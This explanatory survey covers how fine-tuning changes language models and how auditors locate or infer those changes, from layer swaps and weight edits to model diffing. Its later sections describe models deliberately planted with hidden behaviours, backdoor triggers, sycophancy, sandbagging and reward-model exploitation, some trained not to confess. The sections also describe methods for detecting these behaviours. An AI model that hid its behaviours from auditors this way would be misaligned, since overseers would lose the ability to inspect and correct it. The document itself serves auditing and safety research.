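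In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), by contrast, the first and last quarters of the network hardly mattered. The paper compared two versions of a 64-layer model after reinforcement learning on code, one of which wrote more programs that ran out of time. Exchanging layers 16 to 47 transferred the whole difference in timeouts, and layers 24 to 31 alone accounted for about half. Because both versions had gone through reinforcement learning, the experiment locates only the difference between them, not everything that training changed.

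*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) provides evidence for routing in the middle layers. It studied how post-training changes a model's response to misleading cues in a prompt by swapping attention patterns between checkpoints without changing the weights. Swapping patterns in the middle layers transferred much of the difference in behaviour, while swapping them in random sets of other layers transferred little. As with activation patching, though, weight changes in earlier layers may cause the difference.

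The location of a change can also depend on the training method. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained a model with DPO and an added penalty on its activations at layer 17, which made it less sycophantic than ordinary DPO did. Copying five consecutive layers from this model into the ordinary DPO model reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy. The most effective blocks ended at layer 17 or 18, and their weights also differed most from the ordinary model's. The choice of where to apply the penalty had largely determined the location of the change.

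Swapping layers between two models can show which layers matter only if the models clearly differ on the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their swaps barely affected MMLU because instruction tuning had changed the models' representations so little.

### Locating newly learned facts

Nief and colleagues made transplants more precise by limiting them to particular tokens as well as particular components. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films, such as which actors had appeared together. They then gave each model a sentence naming one actor and checked whether the right co-star was among its five most likely next tokens.

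The model recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance when it used the fine-tuned weights only while processing the first actor's name and the last token before the answer. It recovered almost none when it used them everywhere else instead. In some cases, one position was enough. The model could add the new information while processing the actor's name, which the researchers call enrichment, or retrieve it just before answering, which they call recall.

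Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. To find which weights supported recall, Nief and colleagues trained another copy of each model on sentences of the same form but without the facts they planned to test. They then transplanted weights into this copy from the model trained on the facts, applying them only at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, transplanting the attention output matrices and feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers restored most of the performance. The receiving model had never learned the facts, so these late components did more than pass them on from earlier layers.

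The result differs from the early sources that Sun and colleagues found for formatting instructions, but the two findings don't conflict. A new fact and a new response to an instruction may depend on different layers. The studies also copied different weights. Sun and colleagues always copied a head's query and output weights together and never tested value weights, which were among the most common in Panigrahi's grafts.

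*Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025) also suggests that the attention output matrix is important, in this case for reasoning. Its evidence comes from several kinds of test, including merging weights from two models and training with some matrices frozen. However, it covered few model families, and some of its conclusions rest on reading the models' outputs rather than on statistical tests.

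A transplanted model also combines weights that were never trained together. Nief and colleagues found that their transplanted models sometimes gave most of the probability to common words such as "the", perhaps because mixing the weights made the predictions uncertain. A transplant may therefore fail because the copied weights don't work with the base model's weights, even if the copied weights matter in the fine-tuned model.

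## Training or editing only chosen layers

Training only a chosen block of layers creates a new fine-tune, rather than testing an existing one as transplanting weights does. If the model learns the task well, changing that block is enough to produce the new behaviour. But as with the two-step model and the freezing experiments on BERT, ordinary training may put the behaviour elsewhere.

### Matching the layers to the data

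Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that the best layers to train depend on how the new data differ from the old. They worked with image classifiers, mostly with three or four blocks of layers and a final output layer. After training a classifier on a large dataset, they fine-tuned one block at a time on a small set of images that differed from the original data in a known way.

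| New data | Best part to train | Accuracy, best part only | Accuracy, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images, such as blurred ones | First block | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| New subtypes of familiar categories, such as different vegetables | A middle block | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| The same images with the labels reversed | Last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% |

Training one block probably helped partly by limiting overfitting. On corrupted images, its advantage over training every layer shrank as the researchers added more data.

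A network with a single neuron shows why the right layer can matter:

y = v × max(0, b × x).

Let b = v = 1, so that an input of 3 gives 3. If the new data reverse the input's sign, −3 should now give 3. The neuron outputs 0, so changing v has no effect, but setting b to −1 gives the right answer. If the input stays at 3 and the target becomes −3, no value of b works, because the neuron's output is never negative, but setting v to −1 does. Lee and colleagues prove more general versions of both cases. If the input and the target both change sign, b and v have to change together. Training either layer alone then fails, so a block that fails when trained alone may still need to be trained.

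In another experiment, Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one part of a trained classifier, so they knew where the problem was. They then tried to repair the damage by training each part separately. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Part trained | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
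| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

When the noise was in one of the three blocks, training that block repaired the damage far better than training any other part. But when the noise was in the last layer, training the third block worked as well as training the last layer itself. Lee and colleagues overlook this case when they say that training the damaged part works better than training any other. Anyone who assumed that the damage was in whichever part was best to train could have wrongly picked the third block.

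Finding the best block by trial takes a separate training run for each block. A rule that takes less compute gives higher learning rates to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. It matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven main datasets, but when the labels were reversed it reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for training only the best block.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

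*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether locating a fact in a language model shows where to change it. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, had learned in pre-training.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original feed-forward outputs in five neighbouring layers and measure

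tracing effect = (restored probability − noised probability) / (original probability − noised probability).

If restoring the five layers raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

Next, they used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer instead. ROME changes one feed-forward matrix in a single layer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

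Tracing did not reliably identify the best place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages make the result look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from its failure there, which left little for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and used other methods, including fine-tuning one or five layers with a limit on how far the weights could move. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in any of these tests.

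As an explanation, Hase and colleagues propose that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer may override information that the model adds in other layers. So a successful edit to a layer doesn't confirm that the layer held the original fact, especially if edits elsewhere work just as well. The researchers tested only simple facts in two older models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

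### Middle layers in supervised fine-tuning

Training only the layers that ordinary fine-tuning changes most, such as the top layers of OLMo 2, can work poorly. Zhao and colleagues compared adapters placed in different fifths of each model, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly equal. Adapters in the middle usually learned grade-school mathematics best.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, training adapters in only the second fifth of the layers, counting from the input, gave an accuracy of 0.375, compared with 0.28 for adapters in every layer. In the 32-billion-parameter model, training the second and third fifths together gave 0.32, compared with 0.29 for every layer and 0.25 for the first fifth. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth gave 0.135, compared with 0.19 for every layer.

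Like Merchant and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues attribute the large changes in the top layers to a stronger error signal there. When only the top layers can change, their input still comes from the frozen layers below, and that input may not be enough for a new reasoning task.

The best segment differed between model sizes. Picking the best of several segments after seeing the scores also gives that segment an advantage over a single all-layer baseline.

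A finer test on toxic language, which divided the 13-billion-parameter model into tenths, only partly supports the middle-layer rule. Accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first tenth to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the last. The seventh and eighth tenths scored 0.450 and 0.422, no better than the first, although Zhao and colleagues describe everything between 20% and 80% of the model's depth as a stable region. The evidence for avoiding the last layers is stronger than the evidence for choosing any particular range in the middle.

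### Choosing layers by Fisher information

In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) look for layers where small weight changes would have a large effect on the task. Like Zhang and colleagues in the sparsity research, they use Fisher information, but they calculate it from the responses in the training data rather than the model's own. They score each layer by averaging the squared derivatives over all its weights. With one training example and two weights in a layer, derivatives of 0.3 and 0.1 would give a score of (0.09 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.05. In Llama models, scores were generally high in the early layers, fell with depth and rose again near the output.

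Because these gradients require a lot of computation, Pang and colleagues instead measure the cosine similarity between the vector that enters a layer and the vector that leaves it. They train only layers with a similarity below 0.85. Layers with lower similarity tend to have higher Fisher scores, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91. Calculating the similarities took 2.8 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model.

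They fine-tuned four models on mathematics and used commonsense questions to check whether the models kept their other abilities. "Random" means the same number of layers, chosen at random. All figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Maths, all layers | Maths, random | Maths, selected | Commonsense before | After, all layers | After, random | After, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
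| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.8 | 51.4 | 52.2 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.0 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 32.0 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.4 | 55.7 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

Training the selected layers beat training random ones by only 0.5 to 1.6 points on mathematics, and by 1.4 to 7.7 points on commonsense questions. Training fewer layers also helped there, even when the layers were chosen at random. In Llama-3.2-3B, training random layers scored 12.9 points higher than training every layer, and training the selected layers scored 14.3 points higher.

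Some of the differences between commonsense scores in the table may also reflect how well each model handles the answer format, not just how much of its old ability it kept. Llama-3-8B scored 32.0% before fine-tuning and 61.7% after all its layers were trained on computer code. Code is unlikely to have taught it that much common sense, so the original model more likely had trouble with the format.

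### Choosing layers by their function

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) divide a model into stages according to what its layers appear to do. They compared activations for the same question in different languages. Their similarity rose in the early layers, stayed high in the middle and fell near the output. They interpret this as the model turning language into concepts, reasoning with them and turning the result back into language. They also separate "active" reasoning layers from "idle" ones, which barely change the vectors they receive.

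To choose which stage to train, they measured accuracy twice for each one, first with only that stage's weights rounded to 4 bits and then with all the other weights rounded instead. They chose the stage with the largest gap between the two results.

This procedure selected layers 3 to 20 or 3 to 22 of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three logic datasets, but only the first two layers for grade-school mathematics. Training those two layers gave 74.0% accuracy on the mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for adapters in every layer and 67.9% for the active reasoning layers.

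However, the diagnosis behind this choice was weak. The gap was 3.1 points for the first two layers and 2.0 for the active reasoning layers, but the accuracies had standard deviations of 1.5 to 2.5 points, so a repeat could easily have selected the active reasoning layers instead. The two-layer adapter also had one sixteenth as many parameters as the all-layer one, so its smaller size may partly explain its success.

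### How the recommendations compare

The studies recommend different layers even for similar tasks. The table also includes two other methods. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) placed adapters in five layers at different depths and compared the results. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (Zuo, Huang and Wang, 2026) ranked layers by how much disabling their components changed a fine-tuned model's predictions.

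| Study | Model | Task | Best or highest-ranked layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | Grade-school mathematics | Second fifth from the input |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama models | Mathematics and code | Mainly early layers and the last few |
| Shao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Grade-school mathematics | First 2 of 32 |
| Shao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Logic | 3rd to 20th or 22nd |
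| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Mathematics and logic | 4th to 24th or 26th of 28 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Grade-school mathematics | Five in the middle |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Grade-school mathematics | Five near the input |
| Zuo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Instructions, code and dialogue | First three, plus others that vary by dataset |

Some of the disagreement comes from how many layers each study selects. Shao and colleagues select up to 23 of Qwen2's 28 layers, leaving out as few as five.

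Zuo and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that the most important layers depend on the task. They listed the seven most important of 24 layers for each of four datasets. On average, two lists shared 39.5% of the layers that appeared in either, compared with about 18% for random lists. But in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, repeating the selection with different samples of 30 inputs gave an average overlap of only 65%, so some of the apparent difference between tasks may come from sampling.

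### Whether selection rules beat simple baselines

A fair test of a rule for choosing layers compares it with a random choice of the same number of layers, using the same adapter size. Pang and colleagues' rule beat random layers in this test, though by small margins on mathematics. Zuo and colleagues' rule chooses layers by disabling components of the base model, so it doesn't require fine-tuning the model first. Its choice of 12 out of 36 layers beat a random choice, the first 12 layers and the last 12.

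Other rules for choosing layers have not beaten random selection. *AQLoRA* (2026) ranked layers by the density of their weights, which did worse than random selection in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) used activations to choose 8 of 36 layers in Qwen 2.5 3B for a scheduling task. Accuracy was 39.8%, compared with 40.7% for random layers, a difference well within the variation between runs.

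Even spacing is also a strong baseline. Xu and colleagues compared it with early, middle and late placement on four tasks in two models. Some of their results, in per cent, were:

| Model and task | Early five | Middle five | Late five | Evenly spaced five | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, grade-school mathematics | 7.9 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 20.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, MathQA | 22.6 | 23.3 | 22.9 | 24.3 | 25.8 |
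| Qwen3-8B, grade-school mathematics | 75.8 | 70.0 | 61.3 | 68.4 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MathQA | 53.2 | 53.4 | 50.4 | 54.7 | 55.7 |

Even spacing was the best five-layer choice in three of the eight combinations of model and task, and within 0.4 points of the best in three more. Xu and colleagues suggest that nearby layers interact strongly, so adapters placed close together are partly redundant. They prove that spreading adapters out gives a larger guaranteed improvement if these interactions weaken with distance and the updates are small.

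Training every layer beat every five-layer choice in seven of the eight combinations. But each layer's adapter was the same size, so the all-layer version had more than six times as many trainable parameters. In Zuo and colleagues' comparison, the version with fewer parameters did better. Adapters in 8 of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 59.1% on commonsense tasks, compared with 56.9% for adapters of the same rank in every layer, which had 3.5 times as many parameters. This is a clear gain in efficiency, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the choice of layers or from training fewer parameters.

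Shao and colleagues did match the number of trained parameters when they compared their method with AdaLoRA, which divides a fixed budget among all layers and adjusts the division during training. Training only their selected layers did better in seven of eight comparisons, but in some tests AdaLoRA hardly improved on the models without fine-tuning. On one logic dataset it lowered Qwen2's accuracy from 34.3% to 18.0%, which suggests that its training settings were unsuitable. Ordinary LoRA with a lower rank in every layer would be a clearer control. For the two-layer mathematics adapter, rank 4 in all 32 layers would use the same number of parameters as rank 64 in two.

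### Whether a rule carries over to a new model

A choice of layers that works for one model or task can also work for closely related ones. Xu and colleagues used two text-generation tasks to predict that the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and Large would work well on a third. On that task, middle layers scored 11% higher than random layers in the medium model and only 1% higher in the large one. They scored 111% and 74% higher, respectively, than late layers, which were the worst choice available.

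The pattern did not hold in newer models. Early layers were best for grade-school mathematics in Qwen3-8B, while in Llama-2-7B every choice of five layers did about equally badly. Xu and colleagues conclude that there is no universal rule.

Choosing layers separately for each model is more promising than reusing a list of layers, and it usually takes little compute. Zuo and colleagues report that, in each of eight models, training only the half of the layers their method ranked highest scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher than training all of them.

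Even then, the same procedure can have different results in different models. In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) trained the half of the layers that changed their inputs most, much as Pang and colleagues did. This improved most mathematics and coding scores in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B but slightly lowered all of them in Gemma-7B. In DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, their rule lowered the average score by 0.27 points compared with training every layer, while an earlier rule based on Fisher information lowered it by 7.68. Pang and colleagues found that the two kinds of measure rank layers similarly in Llama and Mistral, but that evidently doesn't guarantee similar results in a different kind of model.

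## Inferring what a finished fine-tune learned

An auditor may have a fine-tuned model and its base model but not the training data. Most of the methods described so far are then of limited use, because they require the auditor to know the behaviour in advance. Weight patching needs prompts that contain the instruction, circuit tracing needs a score for the right answer, and choosing layers needs a task to train on. The auditor has to find out what the fine-tuning taught the model, and may not need to know which layers changed.

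Testing such methods requires a known answer, as it did with the small counting models. Researchers therefore fine-tune a model to plant a behaviour in it, then check whether a method can identify that behaviour. They call these models "model organisms", after the species that biologists study in the laboratory.

### Models with planted behaviours

Several kinds of planted behaviour recur in this research:

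- **False facts.** The training data are synthetic documents that treat a false claim as true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F.
- **Secret words.** "Taboo" models give hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it.
- **Subliminal preferences.** One model learned to love cats from training on nothing but sequences of numbers.
- **Emergent misalignment.** The training data contain one narrow kind of bad advice, but the model then behaves badly on other subjects too.

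Emergent misalignment is the most important of these for safety. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, credit the finding to Betley and colleagues (2025) and distinguish it from an earlier discovery that even harmless instruction data can weaken a model's refusals. Later test models were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take part in extreme sports. These models are hard test cases because an auditor who correctly identifies the training data as, for example, investment tips has still missed the broader change in behaviour.

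*AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 models that covers 14 hidden behaviours. Its developers trained models to have each behaviour, using either synthetic documents or chat transcripts that demonstrate it, then trained the models not to confess. Anthropic reports that models trained on documents confessed on over half of test prompts before the anti-confession training. The more effective of two kinds of that training reduced the rate to under 2%.

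### Reading activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a narrow fine-tune can reveal its subject even on text that has nothing to do with it. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

1. Run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
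2. At each position, subtract the base activation from the fine-tuned one and average the difference over all the samples.
3. Convert the average difference into words. One technique applies the model's output layer to it. Another, called Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated tokens, and records which token the model predicts next.
4. Add a scaled copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests. This is called steering.

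Averaging across texts removes the differences that depend on the text and leaves a constant shift. If fine-tuning changes one coordinate by 2, −1 and −1 on three texts, and another by 1 each time, the average changes are 0 and 1. In narrow fine-tunes, the constant shift points towards the training subject.

For the cat-loving model, the Patchscope words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its training data contained only numbers. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning across the test models.

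Minder and colleagues tested whether this information was useful by giving it to an agent based on GPT-5, which tried to describe the fine-tuning. They used 33 models with planted behaviours, fine-tuned from seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the general topic, and higher grades required specific details.

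| What the agent saw | Extra prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-difference results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation-difference results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage in finding the topic is large. The paper also describes the agent as over 30 times better at identifying specific details, but this seems to come from comparing 30% with 1%, so a few more successes for the weaker agent would change the ratio greatly. The 91% is also a lenient measure, because an agent could earn a score of 2 on the emergent misalignment models by recognising either the subject or the bad advice. With no extra prompts, the agent reliably detected misaligned training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six models.

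This method identifies the behaviour a model learned, or at least its subject, but not the layer where fine-tuning changed the model. Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer in advance because they expected it to have the richest representations. Internal activations may not be necessary, since *Diff Mining* (2026) compared only the scores the two models gave to possible next tokens and also recovered cake-baking and cat-related words from the same kinds of test model.

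### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its training loss by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part of the base activation:

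new activation = P × base activation + (I − P) × fine-tuned activation,

where P keeps only the part of a vector along the average difference, and I − P keeps the rest. If the difference lies along the first coordinate, a base activation of (1, 2) and a fine-tuned activation of (4, 3) give (1, 3).

In all three models tested, this made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary text, as expected from overfitting. In the third, a Gemma model, predictions on ordinary text became slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

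Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the signal. Even one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples reduced it considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Some signal remained, since one Qwen model still produced some relevant words. Mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the signal fell to the baseline at the lowest mixing ratio, but so did part of the intended learning.

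The method requires no training on example fine-tunes. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, however, so the method works only on fine-tunes with a sufficiently narrow subject. This seriously limits its use for auditing, because developers usually train released assistants on many subjects at once.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much the training recipe matters. They built 61 models from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven recipes to plant false baking facts, a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines. In the most realistic recipe, they altered part of the data in OLMo's original DPO stage instead of adding a separate fine-tune afterwards. They adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often, since otherwise a method might succeed on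 some models only because they showed the behaviour more often.

Four methods of reading the models' activations still gave very different results from one recipe to another. Models trained with the realistic recipe were often harder to read, and models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. No other ranking of the recipes held consistently across behaviours, methods and starting models. A success rate measured on one set of models with planted behaviours is therefore a poor guide to success on another set.

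Training a behaviour into a model can also have side effects, which an auditor might notice instead of the behaviour itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models that showed the target behaviour at similar rates but differed greatly in their ability to chat, and reports that damage to this ability was related to auditors' success. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, agents compared a base model with a version trained to have a secret behaviour, and found differences but not the intended one. The post attributes this to the test model rather than the agents.

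### Crosscoders and false "new" features

Averaging activation differences gives one vector for each token position. A crosscoder is designed to split two models' activations into many concepts, so it is better suited to broad fine-tunes. It extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, ideally corresponds to one concept.

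In a crosscoder, each latent j has a single strength for a given input, fⱼ(x), but a separate vector for each model:

base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) × dⱼ(base) + a constant,

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) × dⱼ(chat) + another constant.

A crosscoder doesn't use a latent to rebuild the base model's activations if the latent's base vector has length zero. Researchers had interpreted such "chat-only" latents as concepts that fine-tuning introduced. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these concepts were already in the base model.

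The errors come from the penalty that keeps the number of active latents small. The original version, called L1, adds fⱼ(x) times the combined length of the two vectors to the training loss. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, fⱼ(x) = 1, and the penalty for each vector is its length d. For the base model, the crosscoder minimises (0.4 − d)² + d, which is smallest at d = 0 because a length can't be negative. For the chat model, it minimises (2 − d)² + d, which is smallest at d = 1.5. Because the base model's vector has length 0, the latent looks entirely new, although fine-tuning only strengthened an existing concept.

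The other error occurs when the crosscoder uses different latents for the same concept in the two models. The L1 penalty is the same for one latent with two vectors as for two latents with one vector each, so nothing discourages this duplication. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly base-only and chat-only latents whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

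To detect both errors, they let each chat-only latent explain the base model's activations too, and measured how well it did. In the example, the best-fitting strength in the base model is 20% (0.4 / 2) of the strength in the chat model. For a truly new concept, this ratio should be close to zero.

They also replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents across a batch of inputs. This rule makes duplicate latents wasteful and doesn't push small vectors to zero. The resulting crosscoder had almost none of either error. Its chat-only latents included concepts such as false information, personal questions and several reasons for refusing a request.

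A crosscoder describes changes in concepts, but only in the layer it is trained on, which was layer 13 here. It has to be trained again for each pair of models, so it isn't limited to behaviours seen in earlier fine-tunes. For comparing behaviour, a language model may be a simpler option. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model comparing the two models' outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

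### Adapting crosscoders to narrow fine-tunes

Even with BatchTopK, crosscoders often miss narrow fine-tunes. If fine-tuning moves an activation of length 100 by 1, ignoring the change adds one ten-thousandth of the activation's squared length to the error. The crosscoder reduces its error more by using its limited number of active latents for concepts that appear often in both models.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a loss for the difference itself:

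‖(fine-tuned activation − base activation) − predicted difference‖².

Missing the same change now means missing the whole target. They reserve 20% of the latents for concepts the models share and do not use them to predict the difference. They also have each model answer half of 200,000 ordinary prompts, then run both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of the new behaviour.

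They tested each method on ten models with planted behaviours. A method succeeded on a model if one of its three highest-ranked latents both controlled the behaviour when used for steering and was most active on related text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, an earlier variant on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders on four each, although the paper elsewhere lists five for one of these.

The emergent misalignment results are the most informative. When Kassem and colleagues added one latent's vector to the base model's activations, the model gave misaligned answers. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment, but the effect was weaker. When the training data was bad medical advice, the latent often produced risky financial suggestions or other harmful ideas rather than medical ones. Fine-tuning may therefore have strengthened a general tendency that the base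 model already had, which would explain why the behaviour spreads beyond the training subject. Another latent controlled refusals, and adding its vector made the models refuse even harmless requests.

The evidence that Delta-Crosscoder avoids false discoveries is weaker. Kassem and colleagues report "0% method-level false positives", but they define a false positive as failing to find a valid latent, which is normally called a miss. They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and correctly found no new latents. This is an easy test because identical models produce the same activations on the same text. Comparing a model with a harmless fine-tune of it would be a harder test.

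By default, they also trained the crosscoder on the fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have. They say that leaving out those data did not qualitatively change the results. Like other crosscoders, this one identifies a behaviour but works in a single layer chosen beforehand. It received grades similar to the Activation Difference Lens's on most kinds of test model and lower ones on the subliminal preference, but it did not need an agent to question the model.

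### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel and colleagues start from the weight difference and produce a description in ordinary language. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, first creates many fine-tunes with known behaviours. It then trains one LoRA adapter, A, so that adding it to any of these fine-tunes makes the model answer a question about its training:

W = W₀ + ΔW + A.

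The adapter never receives ΔW as a list of numbers. ΔW affects the answer only by changing the model that gives it.

In the main test, each fine-tune had a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret three-digit code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on 100 others. On Qwen3-4B, answers to "What topic were you trained on?" scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the truth with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Guesses based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter worked nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. It also worked on higher-rank LoRA fine-tunes and on full fine-tunes, though it was less accurate on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

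It did not transfer to a different kind of behaviour. Another adapter learned to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories. Goel and colleagues then tried each adapter on the other's task, again with Qwen3-4B:

| Adapter | Score on hidden topics | Score on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

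The method also failed to find the secret codes. An adapter trained to report them got none of 100 right in any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model reveal what it can say than to work out which input triggers it. The method might therefore reveal a backdoor's hidden behaviour but not its trigger.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) achieved much broader transfer. They used Llama 3.3 70B for most experiments and built almost 700 fine-tunes in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play and deliberate underperformance. They also added a DPO stage that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. They consider the larger model the most important of these changes.

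On AuditBench, an agent with one of these adapters identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. An attempt counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses was correct. The adapter had not been trained on models like these. It also helped identify fine-tunes that answered harmful requests written in code, succeeding at least once on seven of nine.

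The adapter was less successful with a model trained to exploit 52 biases in a reward model. It reported 16 of the biases, compared with two for the model alone, but never the underlying aim of scoring well with the reward model. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false reports. The adapter tends to describe behaviours from its own training set when it is applied to a model without a planted behaviour. An auditor would therefore need to check each report by testing the model.

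These reports describe a behaviour but don't identify a layer. Shenoy and colleagues placed small adapters in single layers of Qwen3-14B to prompt the model to describe itself, and found that layers near the middle worked best. Those may not be the layers where the fine-tuning acted.

### Describing unplanned side effects

Most real problems, unlike planted behaviours, are unintended. Yoshida and colleagues instead collected 213 fine-tunes published by other people and measured how each one's responses to 1,523 harmful requests differed from its base model's. They then trained adapters to report whether a fine-tune had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as cyberattacks or fraud.

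They also introduced a new kind of adapter that receives the base weights' output and the fine-tuning update separately. The hardest test used fine-tunes and harm categories that had both been absent from training:

| Method | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary self-report adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
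| New adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The new adapter had a modest advantage in Qwen and almost none in Gemma. The ordinary adapter did worse than always giving the same answer. Only about a tenth of the fine-tunes were in the test set, so a few unusual models could affect the results. Both kinds of adapter improved the models' written reports of how their behaviour had changed, but the results suggest that describing an accidental side effect is much harder than describing a planted behaviour.

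Yoshida and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the models the choice between "safer" and "riskier" was determined. The largest effects came from feed-forward networks in late layers, just before the answer. As with the single-layer adapters, this shows where the self-report is produced, not where the safety change it describes is located.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

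*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* tests a method that needs no example fine-tunes. The method applies singular value decomposition to every matrix in ΔW, keeps only the strongest direction in each, and adds the result to the base model. An investigator agent then reads the new model's answers to 15 prompts that invite confessions and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

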